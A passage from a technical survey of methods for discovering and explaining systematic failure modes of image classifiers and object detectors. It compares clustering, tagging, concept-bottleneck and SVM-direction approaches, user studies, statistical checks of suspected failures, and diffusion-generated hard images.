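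They also took random faces and looked at the 50 images nearest to each. On average, at least 80% of those images had only about three attributes in common. When they chose 50 images by their attributes instead, the number was between seven and eight. In a set of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, the corresponding numbers were about 1.5 and 12.

This is good evidence against expecting a cluster of nearby images to match a short description. It is weaker evidence against the SVM, which can work even when images that fit the same description are far apart. Images of two old women may be far apart in CLIP's space because their hair, clothes and backgrounds differ, but the SVM can still put both on the hard side of its boundary if women tend to differ from men along one direction.

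They also make two fair objections to the direction method. It returns one failure mode per class and illustrates it with about ten images, so it leaves most errors in a complex dataset unexplained. People also have to write candidate captions for each dataset, which makes the method hard to use on many datasets. Their objection that neither Domino nor the SVM offers a direct way to test a description on new images is less convincing, because Jain and colleagues did use CLIP to find test images that matched their captions, although the test was partly circular.

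Rezaei and colleagues judged each description by how similar it was to the images in its slice, how much that similarity varied, and how well it separated those images from others in the class. PRIME beat Domino on all three measures. Some of Domino's descriptions were wrong, such as "a photo of the titanic sinking" for a group of foxes. On the celebrity faces, however, the direction method's captions scored slightly better than PRIME's. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the direction method's detailed, hand-written list of phrases, which suggests that a good vocabulary can matter as much as the method that searches it. The measurements relied on models like CLIP, whose embeddings Rezaei and colleagues had criticised as a guide to shared attributes.

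### Larger vocabularies and larger searches

A general tagging network may leave out the attributes that matter for a particular task. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to choose the attributes instead. The model lists attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as sharpness or lighting. It also lists differences between pairs of images from the dataset, and attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. It then fixes the possible values for each attribute and labels every image, so a photograph gets "background clutter: high" instead of a free description.

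A brute-force search over combinations of dozens of attributes soon becomes too slow. HiBug2 speeds up the search by using the fact that adding a condition can never increase the number of matching images. If only eight bears are white and sitting, at most eight can be white, sitting and in the snow. The search starts with single attributes, discards any group of fewer than ten images, and builds larger combinations only from the groups that remain. This was about 115 times as fast as brute force for three attributes and 510 times as fast for four. The search can't prune by accuracy in the same way, because the classifier can do much worse on a small group than on the larger group that contains it.

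Chen and colleagues applied HiBug2 to three models that classified five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They counted a combination of three attributes as an error slice if the model's accuracy on it was more than 20 points below average. This gave 1,086 error slices for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on images and text. One slice was white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the ResNet-18 confused with polar bears.

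These counts are much higher than the number of distinct problems, because the same photograph can appear in many slices and a slice needs only ten images. If a classifier's accuracy is 78%, its accuracy on ten images chosen at random will be more than 20 points lower about one time in 20. HiBug2 removes a slice if its accuracy is higher than that of a larger group containing it, but unlike PRIME, it doesn't require each condition to make a substantial difference. The worst slices are more useful to a developer than the total. Across the three classifiers, the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by only 31%, so many of the failures depended on the model.

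HiBug2 can also suggest failures that the validation images don't contain. An SVM can't, because its direction comes entirely from errors the classifier has already made. One HiBug2 technique replaces an attribute value in a known error slice with the most similar alternative, and another asks GPT for combinations that would be confusing. When Chen and colleagues tested the suggestions for the ResNet-18, performance was 7.6% below average for the first technique and 18.4% below for the second, so the suggestions based on GPT's general knowledge worked better here than those based on the classifier's own errors.

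LADDER (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to propose what the errors have in common. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports LADDER's precision at 10 as 0.86 on Waterbirds, 0.85 on hair colour in the celebrity faces and between 0.32 and 0.54 on NICO++. LADDER does slightly worse than the SVM on Waterbirds and better on the other two. It doesn't beat FACTS on any of them, so using a language model doesn't guarantee a better search.

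### Errors in a layer of named concepts

Konforti and colleagues use a concept bottleneck model to avoid explanations that come from an outside network such as CLIP. This classifier has two parts. The first computes a probability from the image for each concept on a list, such as "black wing" or "medium size". The second predicts the label from those probabilities alone. A wrong label must therefore come either from a mistake about the concepts or from the way the second part combines them.

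Their method, CB-SLICE, works only with the validation images that the model misclassifies. First, it selects the concepts that affect the wrong answers most. It does this by setting a concept to "absent" or "present" and measuring how much the predicted label changes:

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the probability the model gives to concept $i$, $\hat y$ is its original label probabilities, and $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are the label probabilities after setting $c_i$ to 0 and to 1. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. CB-SLICE averages $T_i$ over the errors in each class and keeps the concepts with the highest averages.

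For example, suppose a model labels a landbird as a waterbird with 80% probability and gives the concept "medium size" a probability of 0.6. If setting the concept to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 30%, and setting it to present raises it to 95%, the score is about 0.29. If the model instead gives "medium size" a probability of 0.99, the waterbird probability is already about 95%, and the score falls to about 0.02, even though setting the concept to absent would still reverse the label. The formula therefore favours concepts that the model predicts with low confidence, and it could miss a concept that the model predicts confidently but wrongly.

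In the second step, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by the model's raw scores for the selected concepts. It fits a mixture model, as Domino does, but adds two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mixture}} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}})$$

The first extra term is low when an image's clusters indicate which concepts are actually present, and the second is low when they indicate which concepts the model predicted. Images in the same cluster should then have the same true concepts and the same prediction errors, such as small birds that the model predicts are medium-sized. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of these terms.

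In the third step, CB-SLICE explains each cluster. It again changes the concepts one at a time and measures how much each change affects an image's probability of belonging to the cluster. It uses the concepts with the largest effects as the cluster's keywords and notes whether the model predicted each one correctly.

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other methods on four datasets, each with two known hard groups. They included GEORGE, an older method that clusters a classifier's embeddings within each class, but left out the SVM. The table gives precision at 10 for models whose two parts were trained one after the other.

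| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE came first or nearly first on all four datasets, but each time the concept list included the attribute behind the planted correlation, such as the background in Waterbirds or the colour of the digits. This was a considerable advantage, because the method still had to identify which concept mattered but didn't have to find the attribute without a list.

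Results also depend heavily on the validation images. Domino scored 1.0 on Waterbirds in tests by Yenamandra and colleagues, but 0.53 on an ordinary network in tests by Konforti and colleagues. The official validation set lacks the correlation between bird and background, so Konforti and colleagues drew a new set from the training images, which have it. The new set contains few examples of the hard groups, but it is closer to what a developer who doesn't know about the correlation would have.

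The explanations are more informative than a caption. In one cluster, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds mainly because it wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in this dataset are waterbirds. The model got about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the background alone didn't cause the errors. The caption "a landbird on water" would have described the hard group accurately but missed the mistake about size. In another cluster, the model misclassified a handwritten 3 as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6.

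Sometimes the model predicts all of a cluster's keywords correctly and still gives the wrong label. This suggests that the error is in the second part of the model, which was probably trained on too few examples of that combination. Among the celebrity faces, only about 1.5% of men had both blond hair and no big nose, compared with about 22% of women. A developer would respond by collecting more pictures of such men, whereas a mistake about size would require better training on size.

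These explanations apply only to a concept bottleneck model. Examining an existing classifier would require training such a model or building one on top of the classifier, and the new model may make different errors. Training also requires a list of concepts that covers the possible failures, with reliable labels for each image. CB-SLICE forms clusters only from misclassified images, so a cluster can reflect what is common in the class rather than what is hard. Checking this requires comparing the accuracy with and without the keywords.

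### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Failure modes per class | Words needed | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | One direction | Captions, but only to describe it | Predictions |
| Clusters (Domino) | As many as the user requests | Phrases, but only to describe them | Predictions |
| Tags (PRIME, HiBug2) | Every combination that passes the thresholds | Tags for all relevant attributes | Predictions |
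| Concepts (CB-SLICE) | As many clusters as the user requests | Concept labels for the training images | A model with a concept layer |

Finding more failure modes takes more data. In an ImageNet class with 256 validation images and 64 errors, the SVM can use all 64 errors to fit its one direction, but five equal clusters would have only about 13 errors each. PRIME's minimum of 30 images would rule out any combination of tags found in fewer than about 12% of the class's images. Small classes may only have enough data to fit a single direction.

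The need for a vocabulary matters most when the failure is unexpected. An SVM or a mixture model can collect the affected images even if no available phrase describes them, and a person can then look for what they share. A tag search can't find a failure that involves an untagged attribute. But if the right tags exist, it can separate two low-accuracy groups in one class, such as beavers and whales, and it can show that accuracy falls to 41% only when an ape is black, hanging and on a branch.

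Only the concept model connects a failure with the steps that produced the answer. The SVM, Domino and the tag searches find what correlates with the errors, which is enough to decide which kinds of images to collect more of but not to establish a cause. But they also work on a model that is available only through an online service, without access to its weights or training data.

### Object detectors

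An object detector draws a labeled box around each object it finds. It can miss an object or put a box around something that isn't there. In one street scene, it may detect ten cars correctly and miss a bicycle. If a method marks the whole image as an error, the mark doesn't show that the error was the missed bicycle. Tags also describe relations between objects poorly. "Bicycle" and "occluded" don't record what is in front of the bicycle, and no simple combination of tags describes a dumpster that looks like a truck.

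GH-ESD, developed at Apple, uses whole sentences instead, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some of these from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the dataset. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then looks at each object and judges whether the sentence is true of it. The score comes from the strength of its preference for "yes" over "no":

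$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

where the two $z$'s are the model's raw scores for the two answers. Zhang and colleagues keep a sentence if errors become more common as $c$ rises. They sort the objects with scores above 0.5, fit a line through the errors in each of many overlapping windows, and require the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. The steepest of many slopes can be high by chance, especially as a window may contain as few as five objects. They therefore also tried a rank correlation with a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the results were almost the same.

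There was no suitable test set, so three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to another 21 kinds of failure in segmentation, the task of outlining objects. On the detection failures, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for an adapted version of FACTS. Sentences from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, and those from the dataset alone scored 0.21. It seems that a language model could guess many of the detectors' failures without seeing an image.

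GH-ESD also returned a much shorter list, with 102 sentences to HiBug2's 3,666 combinations. A language model judged that 74% of the sentences matched a known failure and that together they covered 90% of the known failures. For HiBug2, 36% of the combinations matched, and they covered 71%. The test was easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues had replaced all predictions outside the 42 known kinds of failure with correct ones, which removed the noise that a detector's other errors would add in practice.

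### X-rays with reports

Hospitals often store an X-ray with a radiologist's report and details of how it was taken. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* adds this information to Domino. It embeds the image, the report and the details with BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, then concatenates the three embeddings, compresses the result and fits Domino's mixture model to it.

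The reports also provide the vocabulary. For each word $t$, the framework computes

$$DS(t) = \mu_{\text{err}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

where $\mu_{\text{err}}$ is the word's average weight in the error slice and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is its average weight among correctly classified images of the same class. The weight is high if a word is frequent in one text but rare in most others. Subtracting $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ has the same purpose as subtracting a reference caption: it removes whatever is typical of the class. Nobody has to write a list of captions, but the method can only use words that appear in the reports or the recorded facts.

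In one test, the researchers trained a classifier for collapsed lung on data in which medical devices were linked to healthy lungs. With image embeddings alone, 57% of the top ten images in the best slice belonged to the affected group. Adding the recorded facts raised this to 64%, while adding the report made almost no difference. Words such as "tube" and "line" consistently ranked among the most distinctive, so the explanation correctly pointed to medical devices even though more than a third of the top images were from outside the affected group.

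Precision also depended on how many images came from the affected group, which made up only 60 of the 300 X-rays in each test set. When the researchers raised that share from 20% to 30% in the test with noisy labels, precision improved for every kind of embedding. Clustering only the misclassified images of each class, as CB-SLICE does, more than doubled precision for every kind of embedding except the one based on recorded facts alone, but the researchers ran this variant only once.

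## Do people draw correct conclusions from the failures shown to them?

All of these methods give the developer a set of images or a caption, but the developer still has to decide what kind of image the classifier gets wrong. A developer who wrongly concludes that a car's vision system fails in snow may pay for thousands of snowy street scenes that the system didn't need. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people's conclusions are right.

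### A controlled study with 15 people

The study compared error slices from Domino, a similar clustering method called PlaneSpot, and random samples of the classifier's errors. The random samples represented what a developer would see by simply looking through the errors.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot. For each image of a class, PlaneSpot compresses the base classifier's features to two numbers and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct label as a third. It then clusters the images with a mixture model and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 30 errors among 50 images (0.6 × 30 = 18) therefore ranks above one with 10 errors among 10 images (1 × 10 = 10).

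Plumb and colleagues planted one to three failure modes in each of 100 classifiers by mislabelling training images. On simple artificial pictures, PlaneSpot found an average of 88% of the planted failure modes and Domino found 64%. On photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, PlaneSpot found 48% and Domino found 38%, even with more lenient criteria. Both methods did worse when a classifier had more failure modes, and on the artificial pictures this was often because they merged two failure modes into one cluster.

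For the user study, Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any failures. They took four slices from each source for each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), 60 in all. The participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, and three people described each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions.

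Participants first looked at 40 random photographs of an object, then at the top 20 images of a slice, where a red border marked the images in which the classifier had missed the object. They wrote one description that fitted as many of the 20 images as possible, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the images it fitted. They didn't know which method had produced the slice.

A description counted as correct if the classifier did at least 20 percentage points worse on images that matched it:

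$$\text{accuracy on images of the object} - \text{accuracy on matching images} > 0.2$$

The researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to each description. They looked through the closest 80 and kept up to 40 that matched it, without knowing how the classifier had done on them. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the descriptions and left out the other 44. The photographs came from the same test set as the slices, so a few may have been among the 20 that the description was based on.

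For comparison, the researchers used the 100 photographs closest to a generic caption such as "a photo of broccoli". CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views, which are usually easier to classify. The classifier correctly classified 88% of these photographs but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The researchers also repeated the analysis using the whole class for comparison, and then using a different search that ranked images by how much better they matched the description than the generic caption.

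| Source of the slice | Correct, main analysis | Correct, compared with whole class | Correct, different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

In the main analysis, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The three ranked in the same order in every analysis, but the overall share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68% depending on the analysis, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. The 136 descriptions are also weaker evidence than 136 independent ones would be, because each source supplied only 20 slices and descriptions of the same slice aren't independent.

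People who were shown random errors gave a correct description about a third of the time. This may be partly because people can guess that, for example, distant or half-hidden objects are hard to detect.

### Why a clear pattern can mislead

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with 9 for random errors. But for these two methods, the number of images that fitted a description didn't predict whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two methods.

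Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods favour errors. Suppose a group of images has a true error rate $e$, and a method puts a share $s_e$ of the group's errors and a share $s_c$ of its correctly classified images into a slice. The error rate in the slice is then

$$\frac{e\,s_e}{e\,s_e + (1-e)\,s_c}$$

For example, suppose a classifier misses the giraffe in 20 of 200 photographs of giraffes behind a fence, and has the same 10% error rate on all other giraffes. If a method selects all 20 errors and 18 of the 180 correctly classified photographs, the error rate in the slice is 20/38, or 53%. The description "giraffes behind a fence" fits every image in the slice, but the fence doesn't affect the classifier's error rate. On 40 new photographs of giraffes behind a fence, the classifier would make about four errors. If the method had selected only the errors, as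 in an example by Plumb and colleagues, the classifier would have appeared to fail on every giraffe behind a fence.

A tool that helps people build coherent slices doesn't necessarily help them find real failures. Evaluations usually emphasise coherence. For example, *VLSlice* (2023), which presents an interactive tool for models that combine images and text, reports that users could quickly create varied, highly coherent slices. Konforti and colleagues use a stricter measure, the extent to which a slice's images all come from one known hard group. They accept that this can favour several small slices over one large one. Someone who sees only a slice of zebras with people may therefore not realise that the classifier fails on all zebras.

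People also interpreted the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 12 slices they gave three different ones. The standard for equivalence was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs counted this way. A team could benefit from participants' differing interpretations by collecting several descriptions of each slice and testing them all.

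### What carries over to failure directions

The study didn't include failure directions, and ranking images by decision value avoids part of the problem. The decision value of a held-out image, one not used to fit the SVM, depends only on its embedding, so the image can't rank as hard merely because the base classifier got it wrong. A developer who looks at the lowest-ranked held-out images, including those the classifier got right, therefore sees a fair sample of its performance on that kind of image.

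This doesn't apply to the validation images used to fit the SVM. The SVM can fit even random errors, so the hard end of those images may be almost all errors. The bias also returns if the developer looks only at the misclassified images among the lowest-ranked ones.

The other lessons probably carry over. If the lowest-ranked giraffes are all behind fences, a person might blame the fences when the SVM is responding to poor light. A direction can also combine several attributes, so one person may notice white fur and another may notice grass. An automatically chosen caption avoids this disagreement but can still be wrong. An SVM does provide easy images to set beside the hard ones, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should let people compare images inside a slice with images outside it. No study seems to have tested whether seeing both ends of a direction leads to better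 descriptions.

### Testing guesses during the search

Several participants wanted to see more images to check their descriptions. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that lets people do this. A user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The tool runs the model on them, and the user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic.

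The next search combines the topic's embedding with those of up to three marked images, preferably failures, to find pictures like the ones the model got wrong. A support vector classifier then predicts which of the new pictures the model will fail on, and the tool shows those first. Like the SVM of Jain and colleagues, this classifier uses CLIP embeddings, but its input also includes an embedding of the model's answer. It learns from the user's labels for a single topic and retrains in less than a second after each round. When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones, and the user chooses which to pursue.

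Gao and colleagues asked 40 people to test strong image classifiers, object detectors and captioning models, spending 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same time with a simpler version that only searched by topic. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve of them found at least two topics with many failures using AdaVision, compared with one using the simpler version. They also found the task easier with AdaVision, rating its difficulty 3.05 out of 5 instead of 4.10.

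The search is designed to find failures, so counting them doesn't show how often a model fails on a topic. The researchers therefore took 30 AdaVision topics for six ImageNet classes and labelled up to 50 pictures per topic that users had not already seen. They did the same for Domino's automatically generated captions.

| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
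| Generic caption ("a photo of a banana") | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two ways of captioning | 7.3–8.6% | 20.4–25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics were much harder, even for the ResNet-50, which the users hadn't tested. Domino's figures leave out captions that made no sense or didn't mention the right object, which were 62% of the captions from one captioning method and 33% from the other. Some sensible captions also described pictures that the model rarely failed on. For example, the ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures matching "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

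However, ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and the ViT-H/14 misclassified about six of them, so Domino had to produce five slices per class from about six errors. In the COCO study, Domino had a much larger test set, and people wrote the descriptions. The comparison is therefore better evidence that searching beyond a small validation set helps than that clustering is generally weak.

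### Newer user studies and automated judges

More recent user studies tend to record what people like about a tool. In a study of HiBug2 by Chen and colleagues, four practitioners said which of two tools they preferred. In *Divisi* (2025), 13 data scientists thought aloud while using a tool for finding subgroups, and they valued discovering variables they hadn't expected to matter. Neither result shows whether people's conclusions were correct.

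A case in *VISLIX* (2025) shows how little evidence an expert may use. The expert searched for cars in snow and adjusted the selection to include 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. The slice's precision of 0.38 (3/8) and recall of 0.27 (3/11) imply that it contained 11 real cars, of which the detector found 3. The expert concluded from these cars that snow-covered cars and low visibility can affect the detector, even though the selection had been adjusted to include errors.

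Language models can do part of the checking. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) had a language model read every text in a dataset and select those that fitted a description, then used a statistical test to compare a classifier's accuracy on the selected texts with its accuracy on the whole dataset. The classifier was significantly less accurate on 7 of 26 groups with known members, and the method found all 7. It also wrongly flagged comments about gay people, because the classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true group but 63.8% on the texts the language model selected.

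In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) replaced the person with an agent that guesses which attribute a model relies on, generates pictures with and without it, and revises the guess if the model's scores don't differ enough. They tested the agent on 130 models with deliberately built-in dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on beaches. For strong dependencies, a language model used as a judge chose the agent's descriptions over those of simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

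In a further test, the agent identified both attributes in 80% of models that needed the two together, but in only 20% of models for which either was enough. In the second case it probably stopped after finding one attribute, which would also be a problem for a classifier with two separate failure modes. The agent did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that favours men, and Li and colleagues suspect confirmation bias in the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model dates from 2024, so a current one might do better.

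Automated judges also differ in what they measure. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), a language model names groups of words and then checks each name against the examples. This tests whether the name fits, not whether performance is low, and the researchers still had to rewrite or discard some of the names. Zhang and colleagues' method first checked descriptions against errors, and rejected "very distant cars" because errors didn't rise consistently as the description fitted better. Their judge then accepted any description related to a known failure, a looser standard than a measured drop in accuracy.

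### How to confirm a suspected failure mode

These results suggest a procedure for checking a description, whether it came from an SVM, a cluster or a person:

1. Write the description down before testing it, with rules for borderline cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required a person in the picture, and food in the person's hands or the giraffe's mouth.
2. Collect images of the class that played no part in fitting the SVM, choosing the caption or forming the description.
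3. Have someone mark which images fit without seeing the classifier's answers. A language model could do this if it labels about as reliably as people do, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for that.
4. Compare the classifier's accuracy on the matching images with its accuracy on other images of the same class, found in the same way.
5. Check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, allowing for the number of descriptions tested.

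The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose the classifier finds broccoli in 65% of the images that CLIP retrieves for "broccoli on pizza". These images look 7 points easier than all broccoli images (58%) but 23 points harder than the images CLIP retrieves for broccoli in general (88%). If the attribute is common enough, labelling a random sample of the class avoids this problem.

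The number of images matters too. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1}+\frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n_2}}$$

If a classifier is 60% accurate on 40 matching images and 80% accurate on 100 others, the standard error of the 20-point difference is 8.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. With 15 matching images and the same accuracies, the interval would include zero. With 200 images in each group, it would run from about 11 to 29 points.

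If a developer tests 20 descriptions of groups that are no harder than average, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Zhang and colleagues tried, limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted descriptions. It sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which

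$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first $k$ descriptions, where $q$ is the tolerated share. With $q$ = 0.05 and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.3, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The developer would accept the first three descriptions but not the fourth, although its p-value is below 0.05.

Ideas that the developer dropped before looking at the new images don't count towards $m$. But a description revised after seeing the results needs another set of new images, and so does the final topic of an AdaVision session. Even a confirmed description may be too broad, because a narrower group inside it can cause the whole difference. If fenced giraffes are hard, for example, the developer can measure accuracy separately for those photographed in daylight and in poor light.

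## How does a diffusion model turn a direction into hard images?

Testing a suspected failure mode takes new images, and real ones can be scarce, but a diffusion model can generate as many as a developer wants. Jain and colleagues used failure directions to generate hard images in two ways. They gave a text-to-image model the caption with the most negative decision value, or they skipped the caption and gave another model an embedding turned towards the hard end of the direction.

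### Prompting with the hard caption

For cats in CIFAR-10, the hard caption was "a photo of a white cat on the grass". Jain and colleagues used it to generate 100 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model from 2022. They did the same for the other nine classes, and made comparison sets from the easy captions and the reference captions. They used these images to retrain the classifier, not to measure its accuracy. They also wrote a longer list of captions with more specific nouns, such as "Persian cat", but mostly kept to the plain class names because diffusion models handled the longer list poorly, though a current model would probably do better.

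Rezaei and colleagues did measure accuracy on images generated from captions, although their captions came from PRIME's tags and not from an SVM. They used 15 of Living17's 17 classes, leaving out butterflies and dogs because the classifier made almost no errors on them. For each class, they picked two failure modes that had no images in common and two "success modes", which were combinations of tags on which the classifier got every image right. ChatGPT turned each mode's tags into a caption, so "cub", "climbing" and "tree" became "a photo of a bear cub climbing a tree". The researchers fine-tuned the generator on Living17 to make its pictures resemble the classifier's training images, then generated 50 images per caption, for a total of 3,000.

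On average, the classifier was less accurate on images from failure-mode captions than on those from success-mode captions, so a short description can be enough to reproduce a difference in difficulty. But the test had no neutral caption, so this gap doesn't show that the failure-mode images were harder than ordinary ones. Suppose the classifier gets 80% of ordinary generated bears right, 80% of the failure-mode bears and 100% of the success-mode bears. The gap would be 20 points, but only because the success-mode bears were easier. The average over classes is more reliable than the gap for any one class, since with only 50 images, chance typically moves an accuracy of 80% by about 6 points.

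Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can wrongly attach a tag to the animal. ChatGPT turned the tags "gray" and "water" into "a photo of a gray bear in water", but "gray" may have described the water. If so, the pictures would show a different group from the one the classifier failed on.

Prompts can also be derived from the classifier's own neurons, as *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) does with CLIP. To make CLIP mistake cats for dogs, the method finds the neurons that contribute most to the difference between the text embeddings of "dog" and "cat". It then finds misleading words associated with those neurons and adds them to captions about a cat. One such word was "elephant", which few people would think to include in a caption about a cat. However, the method requires access to the classifier's neurons.

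### Rotating the reference caption

To decode a direction without choosing a caption, Jain and colleagues start from $r$, the embedding of a reference caption such as "a photo of a cat", and turn it part of the way towards $-w$. With both vectors scaled to length 1, spherical interpolation gives

$$z(\alpha) = \frac{\sin\bigl((1-\alpha)\theta\bigr)}{\sin\theta}\,r + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,d, \qquad d = -\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

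Here $\theta$ is the angle between $r$ and $d$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that angle to turn. The result is $r$ when $\alpha$ is 0 and $d$ when $\alpha$ is 1, and it always has length 1. A straight-line mix would be shorter: halfway between two unit vectors at right angles, its length is only 0.71. Turning towards $+w$ instead gives easy images. (The paper's main text pairs $w$ with harder images, but its correctness labels put the hard end at $-w$.)

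In the two-dimensional example for the class "old", the reference caption is at (0, 1) and $d$ is (−1, 0), so $\theta$ is 90 degrees. A fraction of 0.1 turns the vector by 9 degrees:

$$z = 0.988\,(0, 1) + 0.156\,(-1, 0) = (-0.156,\; 0.988)$$

The first number is high for faces that look male, so the embedding now represents a person who looks slightly more female. Its decision value has dropped from 0 to 1.25 × (−0.156), or about −0.20. A fraction of 0.3 turns the vector by 27 degrees, to (−0.454, 0.891), and lowers the decision value to −0.57.

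### Why the rotation has to be small

Jain and colleagues generally used fractions between 0 and 0.3, with 0.1 as the default. They don't explain the upper limit, but one possible reason is that $r$ has to supply the information about what makes something a cat. The SVM learned only what separates hard cats from easy ones, so $-w$ contains little of that information.

Two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to right angles. If that holds for $r$ and $w$, the rotated embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the reference caption at a fraction of 0.3, 0.71 at 0.5 and 0 at 1. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 between captions on unrelated subjects, or an angle of about 59 degrees. A fraction of about two-thirds would therefore move the embedding as far from "a photo of a cat" as a typical caption on an unrelated subject. That rotation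 might also move the embedding out of the narrow cone where CLIP's embeddings lie, and the generator would then receive a vector unlike any in its training.

*Diffexplainer* (2024), a related method, adjusts a text embedding to maximise a classifier's score for a class. When the class was "bee", the embedding moved towards "flower" and the generator produced images of flowers. This suggests a bias in the training data, but images without bees can't test whether a classifier recognises bees.

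*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) tests step sizes on celebrity faces. The method measures how strongly an attribute is present in an image's CLIP embedding and multiplies that strength by $1 - l$. Setting $l$ to 1 removes the attribute, 2 reverses it, and 5 turns a strength of 1 into −4. (These values aren't comparable with $\alpha$, which is a fraction of an angle.) Values up to 1 barely changed the picture, and values of 5 or more produced pictures that no longer resembled the real data. The method therefore moves each attribute only as far as the highest or lowest strength found in a set of real images. One could limit the rotation similarly, by stopping when the decision value reaches that of the hardest real images in the class.

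### Why Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not decode the direction

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, which computes a list of vectors called hidden states, one for each piece of the prompt. CLIP then projects the encoder's result into the space that texts share with images, which gives the final text embedding. Stable Diffusion takes the hidden states from before this projection as its input. The failure direction exists only in the shared space, so Stable Diffusion has no input that accepts the rotated vector.

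Jain and colleagues instead used a retrieval-augmented diffusion model, which Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis*. In training, this model receives not only a noisy image but also the CLIP embeddings of similar images from a database. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\bigl(x_t,\, t,\, \{\phi(y)\}\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

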